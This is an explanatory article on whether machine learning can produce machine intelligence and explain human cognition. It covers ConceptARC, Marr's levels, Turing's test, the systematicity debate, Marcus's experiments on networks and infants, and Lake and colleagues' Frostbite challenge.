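# Whether machine learning can yield machine intelligence, and how far learned models explain human cognition

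## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to follow it

Machine learning is a way of programming a computer by fitting it to data, without anyone writing out the rules it follows. Programs made this way recognise speech, beat champions at Go and hold conversations that people mistake for a human's. Their success has revived two questions. The first is whether learning from data can produce an intelligent machine, and the second is whether we could learn anything about how human minds work from such a machine. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over both for decades, partly because people often use evidence on one question to answer the other.

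### Performance, process and explanation

ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The designers built the puzzles around 16 simple ideas, such as inside and outside, and meant them to be easy for people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to OpenAI's model o3. It solved about 76% at the first attempt when the grids were written as tables of numbers. People, who saw the grids as pictures, solved 73%.

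The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle, as one human participant wrote. The rule from Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, was to find the values that occur least often, put them in numerical order and take the second. This fits all the demonstrations and gives the right answer, but it has nothing to do with being in the middle, and it relies on the order of the arbitrary code numbers that stand for colours. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that missed the intended idea or was wrong, compared with about 7% for people.

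The comparison is limited because the human rules covered only puzzles that people got right, and about 19% of those were missing or too unclear to classify. Nobody has checked what rules people would write if they, like o3, had to work from tables of numbers. Still, the case illustrates three separate questions. The first, about performance, is whether o3 succeeded, and it did. The second is whether it succeeded by the right kind of process, which here means using the idea the puzzle was about. It often did, but less often than people. The third, about explanation, is whether its way of succeeding explains how people succeed. The scores and rules provide almost no evidence on this, because a model could state exactly the same rule as a person and still have reached it by a route that no brain takes.

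Low scores can also mislead. When o3 worked from pictures, it produced the right grid for 29% of the puzzles but the intended rule for 40%. Psychologists have long distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how well someone does on a particular test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question.

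Process also leaves traces that a score does not pick up. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short tasks, mostly from psychology laboratories, to 97 people and to three AI systems. On 13 of the tasks the systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the people's. The researchers then trained a program to tell people from machines on those 13 tasks by how they had worked, for example whether they changed their choice after a loss. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it reached 0.88. With the scores alone it reached 0.55. (Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human, which presumably has an interest in the answer.)

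None of this yet amounts to explanation. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that very different systems can produce the same behaviour. Those systems can differ just as much in what we can learn from them about human thought.

### How a machine learns from examples

A spring stretches 2 cm under a weight of 1 kg and 4 cm under 2 kg, and a program has to learn to predict the stretch. Its model is a straight line, stretch = *w* × weight, where *w* is a number the program can change. If *w* starts at 1, the program predicts 1 cm and 2 cm, which are too low by 1 cm and 2 cm.

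Training needs a measure of error. A common one is the average of the squared misses, which here is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. For these two examples, the error is 2.5(*w* − 2)², and its slope at *w* = 1 is −5. The slope is negative, so the error falls as *w* rises. The program therefore raises *w*, here by a tenth of the slope's size, and repeats the calculation.

| Adjustments made | *w* | Predictions for 1 kg and 2 kg | Error |
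|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 cm and 2 cm | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 cm and 3 cm | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 cm and 3.5 cm | 0.156 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.875 cm and 3.75 cm | 0.039 |

Each adjustment halves the distance between *w* and 2, a number that nobody gave the program. The program can then be tested on a case it was not trained on. A 1.5 kg weight stretches the spring 3 cm, and once *w* is close to 2, the program predicts very nearly that.

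A neural network is a learned model made of many simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections correspond to *w*. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which an input layer takes in the data, hidden layers transform it, and an output layer gives the response. The standard training method, backpropagation, calculates the slope of the error for each connection and changes its strength slightly to reduce the error.

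Anyone can see what the spring program has learned by looking at *w*, but large networks have billions of such numbers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to work out what any one of them is for, or what procedure they carry out together. In *Will Machine Learning Yield Machine Intelligence?* (2018), the philosopher Carlos Zednik uses the term "Black Box Problem" for the difficulty of saying which algorithm a trained system has acquired.

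The test at 1.5 kg was also easy because 1.5 lies between the two training examples. For a 20 kg weight, the program predicts 40 cm, but a real spring may pull straight or snap under that load, which the program could not have learned from the two examples. A model's training distribution is the range of cases its training examples come from, together with how often each case occurs. Researchers usually test a model on new cases from that same distribution. Out-of-distribution generalisation, which is harder, means performing correctly on cases that differ systematically from those in training.

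Data alone cannot determine how a learner should generalise. Countless curves pass through the spring's two points and differ elsewhere. The program drew a straight line because its model allowed nothing else. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. Much of the later argument is about which biases people have and whether machines need the same ones.

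The problem also occurs in ConceptARC, where the examples are given with the question. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, proposed removing the two smallest shapes, using the colour codes to break ties. Its rule fitted every example but gave the wrong grid on the test.

Rmus and colleagues found something similar when they trained models further to match the way people work, using three of their tasks. A model's average distance from people fell to 0.22 standard deviations on the tasks it had trained for, but was 0.66 on tasks it had not trained for, no better than for models that had only copied people's individual choices.

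### Large language models and the software around them

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further on tasks and feedback. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and training raises the probability of the piece that came next in the original text. To write, the model picks a piece, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The training text is so vast that, unlike in the spring example, it is often unclear whether a given test question lies inside or outside the training distribution.

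By itself, such a model only turns an input into an output. The harness is the software around the model that supplies memory, tools and a procedure. In the experiment by Rmus and colleagues, the harness sent the model a picture of the screen, received a short structured instruction and turned it into a click or a keypress.

A harness can change a result a great deal. On the picture version of ConceptARC, Beger and colleagues found that o3 solved 5.6% of the puzzles on its own and 29.2% when it could write and run programs, probably because it could then use ready-made image-processing software. On the number version, the same tools made no real difference. It is debatable whether the gain belongs to o3 or to the combination of o3 and its tools, so anyone who claims that "the model" can do something should say what it was connected to.

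### Marr's levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

Two procedures for sorting the list 5, 2, 4, 1 show how the levels differ. One finds the smallest number, moves it to the front, and does the same with the rest of the list. The other splits the list into 5, 2 and 4, 1, sorts each pair, and then merges the pairs by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Both produce 1, 2, 4, 5. They are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. A laptop could run either procedure, and so could a person with a stack of index cards, an example from *From cacophony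 to hierarchy* (2026). Whether a laptop or a person does the sorting is a difference of implementation.

The two procedures produce identical sorted lists, but an observer could tell them apart by timing them. For four numbers, the first makes six comparisons and the second at most five, but for a thousand numbers, the first makes 499,500 and the second fewer than 9,000. In much the same way, psychologists use reaction times and patterns of error to infer processes they can't observe directly.

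The levels are not wholly independent. Marr thought that the choice of algorithm depends partly on the hardware, since brains seem better suited than ordinary computers to doing many things at once. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that in neural networks the steps are also hard to separate from the machinery that carries them out. The levels are still useful for classifying claims. A benchmark score is evidence about the computational level, while a claim that a machine works as people do is normally about the algorithmic level. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* holds that a full explanation of a human ability has to join all three levels, with the physical parts carrying out the algorithm and the algorithm doing the computing.

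### Turing's test and his child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

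Machines have now passed that mark, though somewhat late. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen had interrogators chat with a person and a language model at the same time and say which was the human. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026), they picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Without those instructions they picked it 36% of the time, so they were still right only 64% of the time. Bergen says the model won by making mistakes as a person would, and thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) raises the further doubt that a pass may reflect the interrogator's limits rather than any likeness between machine and person.

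Turing had considered the converse difficulty, that a machine might do something that deserves the name of thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and so fail the test. He called this objection very strong but set it aside because, he argued, the objection would not matter if a machine did pass. Later critics, among them the philosopher Ned Block, replied that how the machine passes matters a good deal.

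In the same paper, Turing estimated that sixty programmers might write an adult mind by hand in fifty years. To build the machine faster, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped the child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The teacher would use rewards and punishments, and also a richer channel such as a symbolic language, because rewards alone carry too little information. If one child machine learned badly, the experimenter would alter it and try again.

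Turing was less committed to the blank notebook than this suggests. He also considered a child machine with a complete system of logic built in, and said that opinions might differ on how complex the starting point should be, as they since have. Lake and colleagues see the notebook as similar to the view that we learn almost everything from statistical patterns in what we sense, but they want machines that build models of the world instead of only recognising patterns in it. Turing also expected that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, which is largely true of the engineers of today's networks.

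### What the disputants mean by intelligence

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues suggest in *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019) that the everyday notion may not refer to any single ability. People differ in mathematical, social and spatial skill, and comparing species is even harder, because an animal can fail a test for lack of hands or good eyesight.

The people in this dispute therefore use the word "intelligence" in several senses. The 1950s proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name required only behaviour that we would call intelligent in a human, which is close to Turing's approach. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so a program that plays superb chess but does nothing else scores poorly. Zednik asks whether the machine's algorithms resemble those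 of the brain, rather than how the machine behaves. Lake and colleagues are interested in learning and thinking as people do, and they say their argument has little bearing on AI that does not try to imitate people. They cite a well-known textbook remark that artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others stopped copying birds.

The chosen sense of "intelligence" can determine the answer before any evidence is considered. A machine that achieved its goals in almost every environment, using methods unlike any brain's, would be highly intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition but would fail Zednik's criterion.

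## 1988–2001: Early arguments that networks cannot learn rules

In the 1980s some psychologists began to use neural networks as theories of the mind, an approach known as connectionism. The older view was that thinking works like a computer program, by applying rules to symbols. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that produced the past tense of English verbs, and they offered it as an alternative to the idea that children learn a rule such as "add -ed". If the connectionists were right, a learner would not need rules to do what people were thought to do with them, but several critics argued that it would.

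### "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"

The best-known argument comes from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). It starts from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this systematicity, meaning that the ability to have one thought brings with it the ability to have others with related content.

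One possible explanation is that the thought that John loves Mary is a structured symbol, made from parts for John, loving and Mary, with John in the place for the one who loves. Anyone who can build that symbol already has the parts and the rule for building the thought that Mary loves John. The meaning of the whole also depends on the meanings of its parts. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* gives the example that the content of "Mary loves John" depends on what "loves" means but not on what "neighbor" means. Building new thoughts or sentences from familiar parts by general rules is called compositionality. A mind that does this with structured symbols has what Fodor calls a language of thought.

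A network can have one unit for the thought that John loves Mary and another for the thought that Mary loves John, but nothing about networks in general requires it to have both. Its designer could leave one out, or training could strengthen one unit's connections and leave the other's unchanged. Using separate units for John, loving and Mary does not help by itself, because both thoughts then activate the same three units.

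Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that one could wire a network to handle both thoughts, and even build a complete symbol-processing computer out of network units. In that case, they say, the network describes only how the brain implements the symbols, and the psychology is still about symbols. In Marr's terms, connectionism would be a theory of the implementation level. *Systematicity redux* puts the challenge as a dilemma: a connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to a language of thought.

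This argument is about explanation, so good performance alone cannot answer it. Even if a network handled every such pair of sentences correctly, Fodor and Pylyshyn would still ask why it had to do so.

### The connectionists' replies

Some connectionists thought the argument attacked a position they didn't hold. Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that researchers had already made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

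Paul Smolensky supplied a detailed method for doing it, called the tensor product. Each person and each role has a code, a short list of numbers, and the network records who fills which role by multiplying the two codes. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus 2003) gives an example in which the code for John is 110 and the code for the agent, the one who acts, is 011. Multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other gives a grid of nine numbers, with rows 011, 011 and 000. If the code for Mary is 001 and the code for the patient, the one acted upon, is 100, then each of the two thoughts, leaving the verb aside, is the sum of two such grids.

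| Thought | What is added | Rows of the resulting grid |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | John × agent, Mary × patient | 011, 011, 100 |
| Mary loves John | Mary × agent, John × patient | 100, 100, 011 |

The grids differ although they combine the same parts, and the network can recover those parts. To find who does the loving, it multiplies each row, digit by digit, by the agent code and adds up the results for that row. The first grid gives 2, 2, 0, which is twice the code for John, and the second gives 0, 0, 2, which is twice the code for Mary. To represent a new person, the network needs only a new code.

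Fodor (1997) was not persuaded. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, he described Smolensky's lists of numbers as encodings of the same tree-shaped symbols that the classical theory uses. Classical theorists also wanted the parts of a symbol to be actually present, so that they could cause things. In the grids above, John's code is visible in the columns, but if the role codes overlapped, it would generally not appear anywhere and the network would have to calculate it. That may matter for a theory of how people think, but it seems to matter much less for whether a network can perform the task.

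Other critics argued that having symbols does not guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can easily write a symbol system that accepts "John loves Mary" but has no rule for "Mary loves John". Classicists must also assume that the rules are general, and connectionists may make a similar assumption about the network.

In 1994 *On being systematically connectionist* listed networks that had been proposed as answers to the challenge, including Smolensky's, and found it generally unclear whether they met it. The difficulty is partly one of definition. Aydede's *Language of Thought* describes the core claim behind these models as the view that a network can combine representations according to a grammar and have processes that respond to that grammar. This is very close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by a language of thought, so the better a network met their challenge, the easier it was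 to call it an implementation of one.

### A network that copies even numbers

Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, agreed in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) that a network with suitable connection strengths can represent a general relation. He asked whether training on examples would ever produce those strengths, a question that an experiment could settle.

His test relation was identity, where the output is the same as the input. In a small version, the learner sees four examples: 1010 gives 1010, 0100 gives 0100, 1110 gives 1110 and 0000 gives 0000. Almost everyone he asked said that 1111 should give 1111, but the network usually gave 1110.

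Both answers fit the examples. All four are even binary numbers, so they end in 0, and a learner that has never seen an output end in 1 has some reason not to predict one that does. His evidence about people was informal, though few readers will doubt it. People and the network have different inductive biases.

The main experiment used ten-digit binary numbers and a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. When Marcus trained the network on all 1,024 numbers, it learned to copy them. When he trained it only on the even numbers, it failed on the odd ones, and answered 1111111111 with 1111111110. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference.

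Marcus described the failure with the idea of a training space. Each digit in each position is a feature value, and an input lies inside the training space if every one of its feature values occurred somewhere in training. The string 1100 is not among the four examples above, but it lies inside the training space because the examples include strings with a 1 in first place, a 1 in second, a 0 in third and a 0 in fourth. The string 1111 lies outside it because no example had a 1 in fourth place. Networks can often handle new inputs inside the training space, but Marcus argued that the standard ones cannot extend a relation like identity to inputs outside it.

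The reason lies in the rule that changes the connection strengths, or weights. For a connection from unit *a* to output unit *j*, backpropagation uses

change in weight = learning rate × error signal of *j* × activation of *a*

error signal of *j* = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

where the target and the output are those of unit *j*, and the output always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that early in training every output unit gives 0.5. The error signals for the first and last output units are then as follows.

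| Example | First unit: target and error signal | Last unit: target and error signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 1, +0.125 | 0, −0.125 |
| 0100 | 0, −0.125 | 0, −0.125 |
| 1110 | 1, +0.125 | 0, −0.125 |
| 0000 | 0, −0.125 | 0, −0.125 |

The first unit has to switch on for some inputs and off for others, so its weights come to depend on the first digit. Training always pushes the last unit's output down, so the unit learns to stay off whatever the input, which reduces its error to almost nothing.

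Training the other output units does not help because the last output unit's equation includes neither their targets nor their outputs. Even if the network has learned to copy the first three digits perfectly, the last output unit's weights do not change as a result. The last input unit is always 0 during training, and the change in any weight leading out of it is multiplied by that 0, so those weights keep their random initial values. When the network is given 1111, a signal passes through these random connections to an output unit that has only learned to stay off.

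The output units are not completely separate, because they share the hidden units, and the errors of every output unit shape what the hidden units compute. Marcus acknowledges this but argues that each output unit must still learn its own connections from the hidden units, however good the hidden units have become, and that the last output unit has had no example that would teach it to switch on.

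### More experience and other codes

Because people have had far more experience than a small network, Marcus gave a network prior training. He first trained it to copy all the strings, including odd numbers, so that its last input and output units had taken both values. He then trained it to reverse strings, an operation that turns 11001 into 10011, using only even numbers as inputs. The network did not extend reversal to odd numbers. People told that WXH becomes HXW and HKX becomes XKH immediately turn SOC into COS, although the examples contained no S, O or C.

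Marcus found the same with words. Jeffrey Elman's influential simple recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word, keeping a copy of its previous hidden state as a memory. Marcus trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". When he then gave it "a blicket is a", it did not predict "blicket". He argued that even training it on 999 different words in this pattern would not have helped it with the thousandth.

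This kind of network could still generalise in other ways. After training on sentences in which John and Bill each love Mary and Susan, it completed "John blickets" with Mary and Susan about equally, which looks like knowledge of grammar. But when Marcus then trained it on "John blickets Susan" alone, it became less and less likely to complete the sentence with Mary. A person who kept hearing "John blickets Susan" would have no reason to think "John blickets Mary" ungrammatical.

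One suggested way around the problem was to code each word by features it shares with other words, so that no input is completely new. Marcus replied that some new items will still have untrained features, and that overlapping codes can be ambiguous. Suppose Arthur is coded by units 1 and 2, Victoria by 3 and 4, Penny by 1 and 3, and Mike by 2 and 4. A network asked for Penny's children should output Arthur and Victoria by switching on all four units, but that pattern could equally mean Penny and Mike.

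A different code solves the problem. If a single unit represents an entire number by its level of activation, one connection of strength 1 can copy any number. The spring program in the previous section had this design, which is why it applied the same rule at 20 kg as at 1 kg. Marcus accepts that such networks generalise freely, but says they do so by implementing an operation over a variable, a placeholder like the *x* in algebra that can take any value. One connection can represent little else. For example, it can't learn an arbitrary list such as a phone book.

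### Rules in seven-month-old infants

People might learn such rules late, at school or through language. In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues reported three experiments, each with 16 infants about seven months old.

In the first experiment, an infant sat on a parent's lap and heard about two minutes of artificial speech, made up of 16 three-syllable "sentences" played three times each. Half the infants heard sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". The other half heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The infants then heard sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Each test sentence repeated from a loudspeaker behind a flashing light until the infant looked away for two seconds or 15 seconds had passed. Because the syllables were new, the infants could not use statistics about which syllable tends to follow which. If they looked longer during one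 pattern than during the other, they must have picked up something more abstract.

| Patterns compared | Average looking time, familiar pattern | Average looking time, unfamiliar pattern | Infants who looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| ABA and ABB, with speech sounds controlled | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| AAB and ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

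Infants in the first experiment could have learned a sequence such as voiced, unvoiced, voiced and recognised it in the new syllables. The vocal cords vibrate for a voiced consonant such as "g", but not for an unvoiced one such as "t". To prevent this shortcut, the second experiment used only voiced consonants during familiarisation and contrasted voiced with unvoiced ones only in the test. The third experiment compared two patterns that both contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not tell them apart just by noticing a repetition. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants can extract algebra-like rules, such as "the first item is the same as the third", in addition to learning statistics.

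The evidence from infants has weakened since. *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications, reports that Geambașu and colleagues repeated the study closely at several centres in 2022 and found no difference in looking time between the patterns. Marcus's group had also found, in experiments after the original study, that infants learned such patterns from syllables, but learned them from tones or animal sounds only if they had first heard the pattern in speech. One failed replication does not show that infants lack the ability, but the original result is no longer strong evidence on its own. The experiment with binary numbers does not depend on the infant result, since adults can clearly copy and reverse new items.

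### Can a network do what the infants did?

Nobody doubted the result in 1999, and within a year there were at least nine models of it. The arguments over those models are still useful because they show what each side would count as a rule.

Mark Seidenberg and Elman trained a network to sort sequences by whether they repeated a syllable, giving it the right answer each time, and it then sorted sequences of new syllables correctly. Marcus objected that the teacher providing the answers used a rule that output 1 for any two identical syllables and 0 for any two different ones. Seidenberg and Elman replied in *Networks are not 'hidden rules'* (1999) that giving a network feedback does not put a rule inside it. They seem to be right, and Marcus agreed that the network part of their system contained no rule. But the infants had no teacher to tell them which syllables matched, so the model does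 not explain how they could have learned to tell the sequences apart.

Altmann and Dienes (1999), in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*, came closer. They gave a simple recurrent network an extra layer for encoding its inputs and froze the connections further in during the test. Sixteen such networks, trained without a teacher on the sentences the infants had heard, predicted new sentences reliably better when these followed the familiar pattern. Marcus conceded that he and his colleagues had misdescribed an earlier version of this model. But he thought it was matching new syllables to old ones rather than learning a pattern, and he devised a case that would distinguish the two. After training on ABA sentences and some practice with "wo fe wo", the model treated "fe wo wo" as more familiar than "fe wo fe", apparently because "wo" had come last in the practice sentence.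 Marcus and Shoba Bandi Rao then tested infants, who looked longer at "fe wo wo", as expected if they had learned ABA. This was the most informative exchange in the dispute because it tested a case where the two accounts predicted different behaviour.

Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin used a network built to find word boundaries in speech. It did slightly better on sentences with the unfamiliar pattern, at 80% against 75% for the familiar one, and they suggested that this made the unfamiliar sentences stand out to infants. Marcus answered that nobody had shown the difference to be reliable. The explanation also required the infants to hear word boundaries during the test but not before it, although the pauses were the same length in both.

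Thomas Shultz had more success by giving each position in the sentence one unit and each syllable a number, so that "ga" was 1 and "li" was 3. Marcus considered this another network that used units as variables and therefore implemented rules. *Neural networks discover a near-identity relation to distinguish simple syntactic forms* (2006) defends a later model from the same line of work. It reports that the network has no built-in structure, handles sentences outside the range of its training, and learns that the repeated words are nearly identical.

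A more general objection was that infants might hear directly whether a sound is the same as the last one. Ordinary statistical learning could then distinguish the patterns, because ABB would always be "different, same" and AAB "same, different", whatever the syllables. Marcus would presumably call such a sameness detector an operation over variables. Because he could give this reply about any network that succeeds, his position can look impossible to refute. He denied that it was a tautology, arguing that the networks he criticised could represent every function he tested but failed to learn them. This is a fair answer for those networks, but it does not settle whether the successful ones should be described as operating over variables.

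### *The Algebraic Mind*

Marcus brought these arguments together in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, where he argued that minds perform operations over variables. English speakers form "walking" from "walk" by a rule that adds "-ing" to any verb stem, and they will just as readily produce "outgorbacheving". A system that does this must be able to distinguish a variable from its current value, bind the two together, apply operations such as copying to any value, familiar or not, and learn relations between variables from examples.

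He suspected that the brain stores values in something like a computer's registers, which are small memory cells that can change immediately and then hold their contents. A driver who always parks in lot L but today used lot E can remember this after parking there once, and slow changes to well-trained connections would not easily explain that. He said he knew of no direct evidence on what form such registers might take in the brain.

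He found further evidence in the English past tense, where the connectionists had started. People inventing a past tense find "splang" natural for "spling", which resembles "sing" and "ring", but do not like "nast" for "nist". Adding "-ed" does not depend on resemblance in this way, and "ploamphed" is as acceptable as "plipped". When Sandeep Prasada and Steven Pinker tested Rumelhart and McClelland's network on unusual verbs, it produced oddities such as "freezled" for "frilg". Frequency does not seem to explain the difference between regular and irregular forms, because the German plural in "-s" behaves as a default in much the same way but applies to fewer than 10% of nouns. Marcus, Pinker and others concluded that people use a rule for regular verbs and an associative memory, perhaps somewhat like a neural network, for irregular ones.

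*The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus, 2001) makes a narrower claim against neural networks than its reputation as an attack on them suggests. The claim concerns networks that spread each variable over many units and learn by backpropagation or similar methods, which adjust each connection using only local information. Marcus argued that these networks can implement operations over variables if someone sets the weights by hand, but that they do not learn operations that extend to untrained units. He wrote that the networks then under discussion occupied "just a small corner" of the possible ones, and he wanted researchers to explore the rest. He also did not think that all of cognition works by rules. In one study of pointing, researchers secretly altered the feedback people received at one or two locations. People adjusted their aim at those locations, and adjusted it less the further away they pointed,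 much as a network with no general rule might.

In 2001 Marcus left open whether a different learning method might succeed. Smolensky and colleagues were then working on methods without the strict locality of backpropagation, and Marcus thought this work deserved further study. If it succeeded, he added, researchers would still have to find out whether the result was an alternative to operations over variables or an implementation of them. He returned to the problem in 2018 in a list of ten concerns about deep learning, and from that year other researchers tested directly whether newer networks can recombine familiar parts.

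## 2015–2017: Lake and colleagues on building causal models

Marcus's questions about rules were still open when neural networks became the leading technology in AI. In 2012 a network with many hidden layers, an approach called deep learning, nearly halved the error rate on the hardest test of object recognition. Similar networks soon became standard in speech recognition and learned to play video games. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake and three colleagues, cognitive scientists at New York University, MIT and Harvard, accepted these successes and asked whether the networks learned the way people do. The article circulated in 2016 and appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2017, with 27 commentaries and a reply.

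Lake and colleagues contrast two views of learning. In the first, learning is pattern recognition. The learner finds features that go with a label or a high score across many examples, and uses them to predict the label or score of the next case. In the second, learning is model building. The learner works out what produced the examples and so forms a causal model, a representation of what causes what, which it can use to predict, explain, imagine alternatives and plan.

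The spring program from the first section shows the difference. If someone cuts the spring in half, the program still predicts 2 cm per kilogram, because it represents weights and stretches but nothing about the spring itself. A person who knows that each coil opens a little under the load can work out that half the coils will give half the stretch, without seeing any examples.

Lake and colleagues contrasted pattern recognition with model building, not neural networks with other programs. They thought that some networks of the 1980s came closer to model building than the large image classifiers of the 2010s did. They also wanted to keep pattern recognition, as a way to make model building fast.

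### The Frostbite challenge

In 2015 researchers at Google's AI company DeepMind published the Deep Q-Network, or DQN. It learned to play 49 Atari video games using only the pixels on the screen and the score, and it reached human level or better on 29 of them. It had particular trouble with *Frostbite*, a 1983 game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping on drifting ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and blue floes add nothing. The player can collect fish for extra points but must avoid birds, bears and the water. To finish the level, the player has to get into the completed igloo before time runs out.

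The DQN learns from rewards, which is called reinforcement learning. For each action *a* in each situation *s*, it estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible from then on. Suppose its estimate for a jump is 40 points. The jump earns 10 points, and the best move from the new position has an estimated value of 50. These add up to 60, so training changes the connections to move the estimate from 40 towards 60. (The real calculation counts later points slightly less than immediate ones.) Researchers call this method model-free because the DQN learns which actions lead to rewards without separately representing what floes and birds do.

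The DQN trained on 200 million frames of *Frostbite*, equal to about 924 hours of play, and replayed each frame from memory about eight more times. DeepMind compared it with a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. The DQN's score was still less than 10% of the tester's. Later versions scored much higher but also learned slowly.

| Player | Experience of *Frostbite* | Share of the professional's score |
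|---|---|---|
| Random play | none | about 1.5% |
| Original DQN | 924 hours | under 10% |
| DQN with better use of its memory | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| The same | 116 hours | 19% |
| The same | 231 hours | 46% |
| The same | full training | 83% |
| DQN that also shares connections more efficiently | full training | 96% |

The later scores come from a test that starts the game at many points taken from human play, so that a network cannot succeed by memorising one long sequence of moves. The journal version of Lake and colleagues' article uses the standard test, which starts at the beginning of the game. The best network scored 172% on that test. By 2017, the remaining gap was in sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, rather than in final scores.

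Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, two of Lake's coauthors, tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play. The professional had averaged 4,335 points. Ullman scored 3,520 after about five minutes, 3,510 after ten and 7,810 after fifteen, and Tenenbaum scored 4,060, 4,920 and 6,710 over at most twenty minutes. The trial was informal, both players knew what they hoped to show, and their scores come from single games while the professional's is an average. But they played for minutes and the network trained for hundreds of hours, so a more careful trial would hardly close the gap.

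Lake and colleagues also list eleven other goals that a *Frostbite* player might have. The player could try for the lowest possible score, get as close as possible to a target such as 300 points without passing it, or beat a friend by a margin small enough not to embarrass them. The player could also try to stay alive as long as possible, die as soon as possible, or finish each level just before freezing. The remaining goals are to reach the furthest unexplored level whatever the score, look for hidden surprises, catch as many fish as possible, step on every floe exactly once, and teach a friend the game efficiently. Lake and colleagues argue that people can take up such goals with little or no practice, while the DQN would have to train again. They present this as a conjecture and report no experiment on it, though most people who have played video games will probably find it plausible.

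One of the article's reviewers objected that the comparison was unfair. A person comes to *Frostbite* after years of solving related problems, but the DQN starts from nothing, so the two are doing different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed and said that this was another way of putting their point. People never start from scratch, and a machine that is to learn as they do must also bring knowledge to a new task. This is a good reply, but it means the 924 hours are evidence of how much prior knowledge helps. They don't show that the DQN's learning method is worse than a person's, because nobody knows how a person with no experience of the world would play.

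An obvious remedy is to give the network prior experience too. A system called Actor-Mimic first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about 18.5 hours of play per game. It then needed one or two million frames of a new game to reach scores that might have taken an untrained DQN four or five million. A million frames is more than four hours of play, whereas Lake and colleagues found, again informally, that people needed a few minutes. Experience of other games helped the networks of 2016, but they still needed far more play than people did (the systems of 2026 are different, as a later section describes). Lake and colleagues proposed several ingredients that might make up the difference.

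### Intuitive physics and intuitive psychology

Lake and colleagues call two of the ingredients, both present in infancy, "start-up software". Whether they are innate or learned, a child has them long before playing a video game, so they can speed up later learning.

Intuitive physics is a basic understanding of how objects behave. By two months, and possibly earlier, infants expect an object to keep existing, hold together, move along a continuous path and not pass through other objects. At around six months, they expect liquids, but not solids, to go through barriers. Someone learning *Frostbite* uses such expectations to see the screen as a set of objects that move and persist, so when a bear first appears in a later level, the player has only one new object to learn about.

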